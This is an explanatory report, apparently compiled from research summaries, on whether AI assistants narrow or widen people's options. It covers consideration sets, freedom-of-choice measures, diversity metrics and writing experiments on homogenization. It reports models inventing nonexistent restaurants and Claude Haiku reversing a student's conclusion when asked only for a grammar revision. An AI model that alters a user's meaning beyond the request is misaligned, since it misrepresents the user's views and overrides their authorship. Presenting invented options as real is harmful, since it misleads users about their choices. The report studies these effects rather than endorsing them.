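# Does AI assistance narrow or widen the options people consider?

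## What does it mean for a person's options to narrow or widen?

People ask AI assistants, which are computer programs that answer requests in ordinary language, to draft letters, suggest business names, compare washing machines, advise on a job offer or book a table. By February 2026, about half of American adults used AI chatbots, and a quarter used them every day, as Chen, Weng and Moro note in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026). Whether this help widens or narrows people's options depends on what counts as an option. The word can cover all the choices open to a person, those shown on a screen, or only the few the person seriously considers.

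### Four sets of options

Marketing researchers have distinguished between sets of options for decades. *Consideration Set Influences on Consumer Decision-Making and Choice* (Shocker, Ben-Akiva and colleagues, 1991) describes nested sets ranging from everything anyone could buy to the handful of products a shopper compares just before choosing. A slightly different division suits AI. The *feasible set* is everything a person could do or choose, whether or not it comes to mind. The *options shown* are those that a shop, a website, a friend or an assistant presents to the person. The *consideration set* is the options the person weighs before choosing, wherever they came from. The *choice* is the option the person picks. For example, someone planning a holiday could go to thousands of places. A travel site might show forty of them, and the person might weigh four and go to one.

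In the research that Shocker and colleagues review, most consideration sets contain three to six products. Which products people consider also strongly affects what they choose. One analysis in that review attributed 78 percent of the explainable uncertainty in people's choices to which products they considered, and 22 percent to their preferences among those products. In an experiment, Prakash Nedungadi changed what people were likely to choose by prompting them with certain brands, without changing their opinion of any brand.

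People can also consider things that are not feasible. Kalis, Kaiser and Mojzisch (2013), in *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research*, define an option as a mental representation of an action that a person might decide on. Their example is someone who thinks of going to see Rembrandt's *Night Watch* tomorrow, unaware that the museum will be closed. AI models often suggest options that are not feasible. Chen and colleagues asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighborhoods of five US cities, and 31 percent of the names matched no real local restaurant, so the lists contained fewer real options than they appeared to.

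An assistant affects these sets differently depending on the request. If asked for ideas, it adds to the options the person sees. If asked for a hotel near the station under $100, it filters and ranks them. A person who has already settled on a week's walking in Slovenia can ask it to turn that plan into a route with beds for each night, which adds no rival plan but may make the others look less developed by comparison. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) describes similar uses inside companies, including summarizing a pile of documents, which also shapes which possibilities reach the manager who reads the summary. An assistant can also expand the feasible set, for example by letting a traveler who speaks no Slovene write to a guesthouse owner who speaks only Slovene.

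An assistant can also make the choice for the user. Developers call a program an *agent* if it acts for its user, for example by buying groceries or booking a restaurant. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) describe a continuum from recommendation through joint choice to full delegation. Under full delegation, the user may consider no options, so that only the agent's shortlist matters. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), where AI agents shopped for customers, most models contacted only a small subset of the businesses in their search results, even when the results grew longer. Only Gemini-2.5-Flash contacted all of them.

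### Catalogues and generated lists

Recommender systems pick items for a user from a catalogue, such as the films on Netflix or the products on Amazon. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2008) divides them into content-based systems, which look for items similar to those a user rated highly, and collaborative filters, which suggest what similar customers bought or liked. Because collaborative filters work from past sales or ratings, they cannot suggest a product that hardly anyone has bought yet, however well it would suit the user.

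Recommending popular products also makes them more popular. Fleder and Hosanagar's simplest mathematical model has two products, white and black, and customers who arrive one after another. Without recommendations, 90 percent would buy white. The system recommends whichever product has sold more so far, and customers follow the recommendation a quarter of the time. White's share settles at about 93 percent. If customers are nearly indifferent (55 percent would buy white) but follow the recommendation three quarters of the time, white's share ends up at either 89 percent or 14 percent, depending on chance in the early sales.

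A language model, the technology inside today's chatbots, generates its suggestions instead of selecting them from a catalogue. Its developers train a large network of adjustable numbers on an enormous body of text to predict the next word or word fragment. They then train it further, often on people's ratings of its answers, to follow instructions and avoid harmful replies. Whether the request is for a list of restaurants or a sonnet, the program computes a probability for every possible next fragment, draws one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore produce a different list the next day, though common answers tend to appear more often. Matz and colleagues expect, for example, that a model asked to name a romantic drama everybody should watch is more likely to name *Titanic* than the little-known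 *In Your Eyes*.

Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, call the brands a language model recommends a *generated set* and contrast it with the shop shelf, the search engine and the recommender's catalogue. A shopper can walk further down the aisle, open the second page of search results or browse the rest of the catalogue. A language model's user has no such stock to inspect. The user can ask for more names, but the model generates those too, and the user won't notice that a brand is missing if they have never heard of it.

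Malthouse and colleagues measured which brands AI models leave out when recommending products. For each of five products, including hiking jackets and cordless drills, they asked six models 40 times each to name up to five brands, with web search switched off. L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer never came up among the jackets, nor did Craftsman among the drills. A list of five can't include every brand, but 240 answers per product left plenty of room for an occasional mention. The models also had information about L.L.Bean, since it appeared in 88.5 percent of answers when the request borrowed phrases from the brand's own marketing. It appeared in 5.4 percent when the request described an ordinary shopper's needs, such as those of a teacher who wants something tough and affordable for field trips.

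Giving the model a catalogue solves only part of this problem. In the open-ended half of Chen and colleagues' study, 94.2 percent of a neighborhood's real restaurants never came up for any of 320 fictional user profiles, and the figure stayed above 90 percent for the newer models. The researchers then gave each model a list of 100 real restaurants and told it to pick ten. The models stopped inventing restaurants, but 41.5 percent of those on the list still weren't picked for any profile. Picking ten at random for each profile would almost certainly have covered the whole list. Some of the omitted restaurants may not be worth recommending, but a user who sees only the ten picks can't judge that. Web search did not widen coverage either. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) suggests that one reason is that an answer composed from search results inherits the search engine's ranking.

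### One person's range and a group's diversity

The discussion above concerns one person's options at a time. In this report, *individual range* means how varied one person's options or choices are, and *collective diversity* means how varied a whole population's outputs or choices are. Individual range can rise while collective diversity falls, and vice versa.

Suppose four friends each think of two holidays, with no overlap, so the group has eight options. Each friend then asks the same assistant, which gives all of them the same five suggestions. If they forget their own ideas and work from the assistant's list, each friend's options grow from two to five, and each could truthfully say that the assistant had broadened their search. But the group's options fall from eight to five.

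If the friends add the five suggestions to their own two ideas instead of forgetting them, each has seven holidays to consider and the group has thirteen, so both counts go up. But their lists also become more alike. Ana and Ben had no holidays in common before, and now they share five of the nine on their combined lists. A simple count of distinct options can therefore miss *homogenization*, a fall in collective diversity that makes different people's outputs or choices more alike. This is one reason researchers use several formulas for diversity. A count also ignores how different the options are from each other. For example, five famous cities may offer less variety than one city and one fjord.

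An assistant may send many travelers to the same places. Banerjee, Satish and colleagues (2025), in *SynthTRIPs*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro web search and asked it to recommend cities from a list of 200. When the request specified somewhere little-visited, 77 percent of the recommendations were still highly popular cities. A request for a less-visited European city with historical sites in July returned Budapest and Prague, although the researchers' database held better matches, such as Ioannina in Greece. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, so the percentage may well have changed.

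This pattern is older than chatbots. Fleder and Hosanagar showed in their models that a recommender can push each customer toward new products and still reduce the overall diversity of sales, because it pushes similar customers toward the *same* new products. *Online Monoculture and the End of the Niche* (2009), a blog post about their paper, discusses an objection from people whom Netflix has introduced to films they had never heard of. These people did discover new films, but the culture as a whole can still narrow if many of them discover the same ones.

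Researchers need a study design that separates the range of one person's ideas from the variety across people. A person who lists ten ideas tends to get stuck near the early ones, which psychologists call fixation, and this lowers the variety of any pooled list. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares only each participant's first idea, before fixation can set in. People's first ideas differed from one another substantially more than those of a language model standing in for the same number of participants. Matz and colleagues add a measure called *distinctiveness*, which is how far one person's choices differ from what most people choose. A person can be highly distinctive and still have a very small range, like someone who watches only obscure Westerns.

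### When a shorter list helps and when it harms

Shortening a list of options can help people. Finding and comparing options takes effort, and the economics of search that Shocker and colleagues review predicts that people will stop looking when the effort of considering another option outweighs its likely benefit. Most feasible options are not worth considering. Kalis and colleagues note that people who generate options do not try to list everything they could do, such as standing on their head, buying seven cans of tomatoes or buying eight. An assistant that removes fully booked hotels from a traveler's list makes the list shorter and more useful.

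Narrowing is a loss when it leaves out an option the person would have wanted. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, warn that people who picture a problem too narrowly can fail to evaluate promising options. This loss is hard for the person to notice. For example, a traveler who would have loved Ioannina but never considered it may still come home from Prague reasonably content.

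We can't tell these cases apart by length alone, and it also matters whose criteria decided what to leave out. *Autonomy* means directing one's life by one's own values and judgements, though philosophers attach further conditions to it. A list cut down by the user's own criteria fits that description, but one cut down by a guess about the user fits it less well. Chen and colleagues found models making such guesses. When choosing from the same 100 restaurants, the models picked more expensive places for richer profiles, which might only have reflected what each user could afford. The researchers therefore stated the same generous budget in every request. The average bill at the restaurants recommended to the richest profiles was still about $13 higher than at those recommended to the poorest.

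Park makes a related point about managers, with a distinction that economists draw between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls the information. A manager may sign off every decision while the system that proposes the menu settles most of them. (Park's title refers to the recommendations a system can produce, and not to the feasible set of a person.)

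### Outputs as indirect evidence

Shocker and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can directly observe which options a person considers. Researchers mostly see outputs, such as a finished essay or a purchase, and have to infer from them what the person considered. That inference can be wrong in both directions. Two students who hand in similar essays may each have weighed six arguments and settled on the same one. A shopper who buys the usual coffee through an assistant may have looked at far fewer brands than before, even though the purchase is the same.

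Abaluck and Adams (2017), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, give the example of people who eat the same foods year after year, either because they like them or because they do not know what else exists. They use prices to tell these two explanations apart. Suppose a person has an insurance plan and could switch to a rival. Someone who compares both plans cares only about the difference in price, so a $100 rise in the current plan's price should prompt as much switching as a $100 cut in the rival's. Someone who never looks at the rival will miss the cut, but may notice the rise and start looking. The gap between the two responses therefore shows how many people were not considering the rival.

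In Medicare Part D, the American insurance program for prescription drugs, whether people switched plans depended far more on their current plan than on the alternatives. A standard model, which assumes that everybody considers every plan, can explain why so few people switched only if switching cost them the equivalent of $1,000 to $1,400. When Abaluck and Adams allowed for inattention, the estimate fell to between $0 and $300.

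Experiments with AI assistants rarely include price changes of this kind. To learn which options people considered, an experimenter has to ask them or record which suggestions they open, try out and delete.

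## How can a set of options be measured?

The simplest way to measure a set of options is to count them. Economists call everything a person can choose from on some occasion an *opportunity set*. They try to rank these sets by how much freedom of choice each one gives, and have debated for decades how well counting the options does this. The same question applies to a shortlist from an AI assistant.

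### Counting the options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, started from three conditions, or axioms, that a ranking might plausibly meet:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: any two sets with one option each give the same freedom, because neither gives a choice.
- *Strict monotonicity*: two different options give more freedom than either of them alone.
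- *Independence*: adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank against each other.

They proved that only one consistent ranking meets all three conditions, and it ranks sets by the number of options in them. Four options, a, b, c and d, are enough to show why. The sets {a} and {c} tie, since neither gives a choice. Adding b to both keeps the tie, so {a, b} ties with {b, c}. The sets {b} and {d} also tie, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} ties with {c, d}. So {a, b} ties with {c, d}. The same steps show that any two pairs tie, then any two sets of three, and so on. Monotonicity is used to compare sets of different sizes. Since {a, b} ranks above {a}, adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} ranks above {a, c}. Sets of the same size tie, so every set of three ranks above every pair.

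Pattanaik and Xu called counting a "naive principle". According to *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (van Hees, 2004), they saw their theorem as a sort of impossibility result, a sign that at least one of the axioms had to be rejected. In their example, someone who can travel only by train has no choice, and neither does someone who can travel only in a blue car, so the two sets give equal freedom. If both people are also offered a red car, independence implies that a train and a red car give exactly as much freedom as a blue car and a red car, which is hard to believe. Judged by counting, an assistant that suggests five rooms in one hotel likewise offers as much choice as one that suggests five hotels.

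*Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) reports that Pattanaik and Xu blamed the independence axiom because it does not account for how similar the options are. The economist Amartya Sen thought the problem was instead that the axioms leave out what people want.

### Weighing options by how different they are

Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, argue that a measure of diversity needs information about similarity. For example, a new left-wing party adds a lot to a ballot with a centrist party and four similar right-wing ones, but little if the four similar parties are already on the left. The simplest version of such a measure records only whether each pair of options is similar. It sorts the options into as few groups as possible, so that all the options in a group are similar to each other, and counts the groups. Two cars then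 count as one, and a car and a train as two. This is crude because it ignores how different the options are. As van Hees points out, a blue train and a red bus would count as equally diverse as a blue train and a glass of red wine.

Bossert and colleagues also describe a rule that uses numerical distances. It removes options one at a time, starting with the one closest to its neighbors, and adds up the distance from each removed option to the nearest one left. Suppose the two cars are 1 apart and the train is 6 from each. The two cars score 1, the red car and the train score 6, and all three together score 7. Adding the blue car to the red car and the train therefore raises the score by 1, while adding the train to the two cars raises it by 6.

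Measures based on distance require someone to supply the distances. Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, expect most biologists to agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon, but not that they differ exactly twice as much. They therefore use only the order of the distances. Their axioms lead to a rule that compares sets by their two most dissimilar members. Under this rule, if walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar ways to travel, those two alone are as diverse as walking, cycling, driving and taking the train. Bervoets and Gravel call this the rule's biggest weakness. Klemisch-Ahlert's proposal to rank sets by their range has a similar implication for free speech. Permission to voice only the two most extreme opinions would give as much freedom as permission to voice those two and everything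 in between. Van Hees finds this odd, but Klemisch-Ahlert accepts it on the grounds that the extremes mainly determine how free speech is.

Van Hees also showed that ranking sets by the distances between options can lead to a contradiction. Suppose a ranking follows two rules, with distance measured to the nearest option in a set. When two sets are tied, adding the same option to both puts the set that was farther from it ahead. When one set is already ahead, it stays ahead if the new option is at least as far from it as from the other set. Consider holidays in Greece that differ only in length, where a one-week trip alone ties with a four-week trip alone. Adding a three-week trip to both puts {1, 3} ahead of {3, 4}, because three weeks is farther from one than from four. Adding a two-week trip then keeps {1, 2, 3} ahead of {2, 3, 4}, because it is one week from the nearest option in either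 set. But if the two-week trip is added first and the three-week trip second, {2, 3, 4} ends up ahead. Bossert and colleagues' removal rule gives both final sets a score of 3, which avoids the contradiction only because the set that was ahead after the first addition loses its lead.

### Weighing options by what people want

Sen compares two people who would like to walk home, one allowed only to walk and the other allowed only to hop on one leg. Each has one option, but Sen thought it absurd to call them equally free. *Ranking opportunity sets, indirect utility and indifferences* (Potoms and Lauwers, 2012) takes up another of Sen's examples, the option of being beheaded at dawn. Adding it to twelve options that are all equally good raises the count to thirteen.

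A measure can take the person's own preferences into account by judging a set by its best option. Adding the execution then doesn't raise the score, but neither does adding anything else the person likes less than their favorite, so a list with only the favorite on it scores as high as the whole catalogue. Potoms and Lauwers observe that this measure no longer takes freedom into account at all. An assistant that guessed the favorite correctly and showed only that item would get a perfect score. Their compromise compares the best options first and, if those tie, counts how many options in each set are as good as the best. The execution still adds nothing, but removing one of the twelve good options now lowers the score. For a person with a single clear favorite, though, the compromise gives the same answer as looking at the best option alone. Any measure based on a person's own preferences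 also has trouble with options that the person has never heard of and so cannot rank.

*On Preference, Freedom and Diversity* (Peragine and Romero-Medina, 2001) explains a 1982 proposal by Jones and Sugden to use the preferences that a reasonable person might have in the chooser's place. One version counts the options in the set that some reasonable person might pick. Somebody has to decide who is reasonable, and the comparisons can also go round in a circle. *Essential Alternatives and Freedom Rankings*, by Puppe and Xu, shows this for a ranking of this type, which pools two sets, counts the options that matter in the pool, and favors the set that contributed more of them. Their example can be adapted to lodgings. Three hostels beat two mountain huts by 3 to 2 if each of the five would suit somebody best. The huts beat a seaside apartment by 2 to 1. But if everyone would take the apartment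 over any of the hostels, the hostels no longer matter when pooled with the apartment, and it beats them by 1 to 0.

Preferences do not solve the problem of the two cars either, because some reasonable people prefer red and others prefer blue. Peragine and Romero-Medina therefore combine the two approaches. One of their rules keeps the options that somebody might choose and then counts groups of similar ones. This rule handles the cars and the execution, but it needs a judgement of similarity as well as a list of acceptable preferences, and people can dispute either. Van Hees would leave preferences out of the count, and argues that they affect the value of a person's freedom but not its amount.

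### The formulas in AI studies

Studies of AI assistants mostly use other formulas, partly because their data is typically a pool of essays, ideas or purchases rather than one person's menu. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) separates the diversity of such a pool into three components: *variety* (how many categories it contains), *balance* (how evenly the items are spread across them) and *disparity* (how different the categories are). Counting captures variety, and the similarity rules above add disparity. Balance hardly matters for a menu, where each option appears once, but it matters a great deal for a pool, where the same item may appear hundreds of times.

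The *Gini–Simpson index* combines variety and balance. It is the chance that two random draws from the pool, with the first put back before the second, fall into different categories. It equals 1 minus the sum of the squared category shares. If diners split among three restaurants with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the index is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. If an assistant then steers people toward the first restaurant and the shares become 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the index falls to 1 − (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 0.34, while a simple count of restaurants stays at three.

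*Entropy* measures much the same thing. It is the sum of each share multiplied by its logarithm, with the sign reversed. It is zero if everyone chooses the same category and highest if the choices are spread evenly. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (2026), a study of idea generation with language models, divides entropy by the logarithm of the number of categories, so that it runs from 0 to 1. On this scale, the two restaurant examples score 0.94 and 0.58. Entropy is more sensitive than the Gini–Simpson index to rarely chosen options. Matz and colleagues use entropy to measure individual range, specifically how evenly one person's films are spread across genres such as action and drama.

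Neither formula accounts for disparity. Bervoets and Gravel complain that entropy gives a world split equally between two species of fly the same score as one split equally between chimpanzees and seahorses. Adding more of what is already common can also lower the score. This would be strange in a measure of one person's menu, but researchers want it in a measure of collective diversity. If a thousand more diners go to the busiest restaurant, choices have become more concentrated, even though every restaurant is still open.

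Essays and ideas do not come in ready-made categories, so researchers often compare them using *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning. The distance between two embeddings is usually 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. This distance is 0 if they point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles. *Mean pairwise distance* is the average distance over every pair of texts in the pool.

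Unlike the economists' sums, the average distance between pairs can fall when an option is added. With the distances used earlier, a red car and a train have an average of 6, and adding a blue car lowers it to about 4.3. Copying also lowers the average only slightly. If five equally different ideas each appear twice, the average is only a ninth lower than if all ten were equally different. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* therefore also reports the average distance from each output to its nearest neighbor, which would be zero in this example.

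Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding measures on series of datasets with 10,000 items each. In each series, only one component of diversity increased (variety, balance or disparity), and they checked whether each measure rose with it. Mean pairwise distance is the most common measure in the field, but several others performed better on all three components. Graph entropy, which is calculated from a network built over the embeddings, performed best overall. Finding no change in mean pairwise distance is therefore fairly weak evidence that diversity stayed the same.

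*Inverse popularity* is a measure of distinctiveness. A choice scores higher when fewer people make it, and a person's score is the average over their choices. In the simplest version, a film that half the population picks scores 2 and a film that one person in a hundred picks scores 100. Matz and colleagues use a measure of this kind for Facebook pages, films, books and podcasts. Inverse popularity does not measure range, since a person can score highly with ten obscure films that are all alike.

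### What the formulas leave out

None of these formulas measures quality. Ten bad restaurants with ten different cuisines would score well on all of them, except perhaps inverse popularity. Researchers sometimes ask a language model to judge diversity instead, but then quality can affect the score. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) reports that its judge often rated low-quality text as less diverse, in experiments that pushed some models until their output became unintelligible.

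The formulas also don't measure whether anyone wanted the variety. A vegetarian who asks for vegetarian restaurants should get a less diverse list than someone who asks for any restaurant. Bossert and colleagues similarly do not present their own rankings as measures of how desirable a set is. For example, a political alliance may be stronger if it admits a member who agrees with everyone else.

The result also depends on the embedding model, since each one captures some differences between texts and blurs others. *emb-diversity* (2026), which presents a software tool for these measures, compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics. With an embedding of meaning, mean pairwise distance was nearly the same for the people (0.825) and the models (0.824). With an embedding of writing style, it was much larger for the people (0.348) than for the models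 (0.089). The choice of formula also mattered. Another measure, the Vendi score, was higher for the people (89.0) than for the models (83.8) on the same embedding of meaning.

Even an embedding of meaning can miss important differences between answers. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may use different methods but similar words, or the reverse. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) found that cosine distance did not reliably detect differences in approach with any of four embedding models, including two designed for computer code. Similarity scores are also hard to interpret. In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), the average similarity between answers was 0.2 lower for GPT-5 than for the older GPT-4o, which shows that GPT-5's answers varied more in meaning, but not how much more. The researchers prefer to split answers into separate claims and measure the diversity of those,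 which takes more work but gives a result that readers can understand.

Finally, a score means little without a comparison group. In one of Matz and colleagues' experiments, an AI agent with a profile of the user made choices that were less distinctive than random picks from the catalogue but more distinctive than the users' own picks. Both comparisons are valid. Random picks show how much variety the catalogue allows, and users' own picks show what they would have chosen without the agent. Whether the agent appears to make choices more ordinary therefore depends on which comparison the researcher uses.

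### Matching the measure to the question

All these measures describe a list or a pool of choices, so they cannot be used to tell whether a user could get a missing option by behaving differently (*reachability*), whether the assistant turned a right choice into a wrong one (*counterfactual harm*), or how much the user's actions still influence what happens next (*empowerment*). Here is roughly which measure suits each question about the lists and pools themselves.

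| Question | Suitable measure | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| How many options does the assistant ever offer? | Count | Answers to many repeated requests |
| Are the options on a list really different? | Groups of similar options, or summed distances | A defensible judgement of similarity |
| Did the list leave out something the person would have wanted? | A preference-based ranking | The person's opinion of the omitted options |
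| Have choices piled up on a few options? | Gini–Simpson index or entropy | Categories fixed in advance |
| Have people's texts become more alike? | Pairwise and nearest-neighbor distance, or graph entropy | An embedding of the relevant trait, such as style or content |
| How unusual are one person's choices? | Inverse popularity | A reference population |

The same formula can measure individual range or collective diversity, depending on whose choices go into it. Suppose four people each watch films of a single genre, a different one for each person. Each person has a Gini–Simpson index of 0, while their pooled choices have an index of 0.75. If all four then spread their viewing evenly over the four genres, each person's index rises to 0.75. The pool's index stays at 0.75, even though people who had no genres in common now have identical habits. To detect that change, a researcher has to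 compare people with one another. The chance that films from two people's lists belong to different genres falls from 100 percent to 75 percent.

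## Do people who write with a language model produce more similar work?

In writing experiments, researchers randomly assign people to write with or without access to a language model, then measure how similar the pieces in each group are to one another. On average, pieces written with a model are somewhat more alike. They can be similar in style, in the points they make or in the conclusions they reach, though the evidence is weakest for conclusions.

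### Two early experiments

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone. A second group could press a button to get one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, and a third could get up to five ideas. Writers could not chat with the model or paste its text into their stories. Almost nine in ten of those who could ask for an idea did so.

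Another 600 people rated the stories, at first without knowing that some writers had help. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty than stories by people working alone. They also scored 9.0 percent higher for usefulness, which meant how well a story suited its readers and whether it could be developed into a published book. For writers with access to one idea, the gains were 5.4 and 3.7 percent. Most of the benefit went to people who had done poorly on a creativity test that asks for ten words as unrelated as possible, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

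Doshi and Hauser then used embeddings to measure how similar each story was to the average of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, access to one idea raised this similarity by 0.87 points and access to five raised it by 0.72, or about 11 and 9 percent of the 8.1-point range among unaided stories. Writers with access to the model also produced stories about 5 percent more similar to its ideas, which suggests that they stayed close to the starting point they saw. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, because each writer does better by using the model but the stories as a whole become less varied.

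Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, studied a model that supplies wording as well as ideas. They hired 38 experienced freelance writers, who produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten questions, such as what the most important things students learn at school are. In each session, a writer did one essay alone, one with GPT-3, a base model, and one with InstructGPT, which had been further trained on people's ratings. Pressing a key brought up five possible continuations. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay but could reject them all. They accepted a suggestion about 70 percent of the time, and roughly a third of each essay came from the model.

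Padmakumar and He used another language model to reduce each essay to a list of key points, then measured how much the lists overlapped in wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap between essays on the same question was 0.154 for writers working alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT increase, about 8 percent, was larger than chance would explain. They also grouped near-identical points and counted each group as one distinct point. At one setting, distinct points made up 94 percent of all points in the solo essays and 88 percent in those written with InstructGPT.

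The software recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate the writers' text from the model's. The writers' own phrases were no more repetitive with a model than without one, and the points they contributed were about as varied with InstructGPT as with GPT-3. The extra similarity came from the text that InstructGPT supplied, which made some of the same points in different people's essays. At least within a single session, the model did not seem to narrow the ideas the writers came up with themselves.

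### Style

Writing styles can converge on the habits of one group. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write short pieces in English about their favorite food, celebrity and festival or holiday, and an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. Some wrote unaided. Whenever the others paused, GPT-4o suggested up to ten words, which they could accept by pressing Tab. The most common suggestions for the food and festival tasks included pizza, sushi and Christmas. In a preliminary test, the model switched to Indian suggestions once the text included Indian context, so its American defaults probably mattered most in the opening words.

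About 53 percent of the text in the Indians' essays came from the model, compared with 42 percent for the Americans. The suggestions made essays more alike within each country and moved the Indians' essays toward the Americans'. They affected both content, such as which food people named, and how people wrote. Indian participants using the model described their own food and festivals more as a Western outsider might. Both groups wrote faster with the model, but the Indians had to accept more suggestions for a similar gain in speed, and they edited suggestions in slightly more of the tasks.

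The study is small, and at least one of its significance tests overstates the sample size. The essays by the 24 Indians who wrote alone form 1,104 pairs, and the test counts each pair as a separate observation even though the same essay appears in many pairs.

*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (Inoshita, Omura and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger dataset, starting with 1,375 student essays about car-free cities or the American Electoral College. GPT-5-mini wrote the same number of essays from scratch and rewrote every student essay in three ways, which made 6,875 essays including the originals. The prompts for the rewrites were to improve the essay, to strengthen its argument with counterarguments, and to rewrite it in the model's own way. Students couldn't reject any of the changes, so the results show what happens if people accept everything the model does to a draft.

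A larger model, GPT-5, then scored the essays. Scores for cohesion, or how well sentences and paragraphs connect, had 68 to 78 percent less variance (a measure of spread) after the rewrites. When the rewriting model was asked only to improve the essays, the least cohesive third rose from an average of 2.09 to 4.07 on a five-point scale and the most cohesive third rose from 3.49 to 4.12, which narrowed the gap from 1.40 points to 0.05. The essays' organization also became more alike. Average originality scores fell from 2.86 to 2.05 for the 34 essays with the most original structure and rose from 1.00 to 1.72 for the 505 with the least. Some of that convergence would occur in any second measurement, since extreme scores are partly luck.

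These results concern the essays' form rather than their ideas, since two essays with the same cohesion score can argue opposite positions. The five-point scale may also be too coarse to distinguish between fluent essays.

### Content

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, reports three controlled experiments in which using AI made the words in people's writing more diverse but the ideas more alike. Varied words tend to go with varied ideas in human writing, but that link was weaker or reversed in the models' writing. A researcher who only counts different words could therefore miss a loss of variety in ideas.

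Inoshita and colleagues found a different pattern when they scored essays for perspectives, a measure of how many viewpoints an essay contains and how well it combines them. The students' essays averaged 1.62 out of 5, and the rewrites averaged between 1.97 and 3.43, depending on the prompt. The variance of the scores also rose, by between 4 and 46 percent. This doesn't prove that the essays' content became more diverse. The students' scores were close to the bottom of the scale, which left them little room to differ, and the increase appeared mainly in the Electoral College essays. The score also doesn't record which viewpoints an essay contains, so it could rise across a thousand essays if a model added the same counterargument to each, even though the collection would gain only one argument.

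### Conclusions

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) tested whether writing with a language model changes the position people take. The researchers asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and 55 to write with access to GPT-4o-mini, which participants could use however they liked. Just over half of the 55 had the model generate less than 40 percent of their text, including some who refused to let it write any. The rest relied on it heavily.

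The share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than among people without AI. This increase is relative, so if 30 in 100 essays had been neutral without AI, about 51 would be neutral with heavy use. Heavy users' essays also clustered tightly when plotted by meaning, while light users' essays were spread out much like those written without AI.

The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants decided whether to rely on it. People with no firm opinion about money and happiness may have been the most willing to let a model write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one even without it. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would avoid this problem.

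In a second analysis, Abdulhai and colleagues avoided the problem of self-selection by having models revise essays that people had already written. In 2021, before ChatGPT, 86 university students had drafted arguments for or against self-driving cars and revised them after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. The students' revisions made small changes in meaning, in many directions, while all three models made larger changes that moved the essays toward support for self-driving cars. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because their advantages did not outweigh their drawbacks. When Claude Haiku revised the passage for grammar, it changed the conclusion to say that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

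The size of the change depended heavily on the instructions. The prompt for what the paper calls minimal edits told the model to rewrite the essay at a similar length, so large changes are unsurprising. When the models got only a draft and a request to revise it for grammar, the average shift in meaning was very small, between 0.010 and 0.013 on one embedding measure. Adding the expert's feedback roughly tripled the shift for GPT-5-mini and Gemini. That feedback was often about claims and evidence, so acting on it would require changing more than the grammar. A writer who wants a proofread can probably get one without much change in meaning, but should still check the conclusion.

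The third dataset comes from professional work. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, a detection program classified 21 percent of the 75,000 peer reviews for 2026 as AI-generated, although the conference forbids reviewers to generate reviews with AI. Abdulhai and colleagues took about 9,000 papers that each had one human review and one AI-generated review, so that both kinds covered the same papers. The AI reviews gave an average score of 4.43 out of 10, and the human reviews gave 4.13. (The paper's abstract calls this difference a full point, which doesn't match its own results.)

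The reviews differed more in the topics they covered. AI reviews were 136 percent more likely to cover whether others could reproduce the work and 84 percent more likely to cover whether it would scale up. Human reviewers were 58 percent more likely to criticize a paper's clarity. Reviewers who use AI may already have had different priorities or less time, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference the model caused.

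### How large is the effect?

*Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI, and found that those who used it produced slightly more similar work. The conference version of the analysis, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334.

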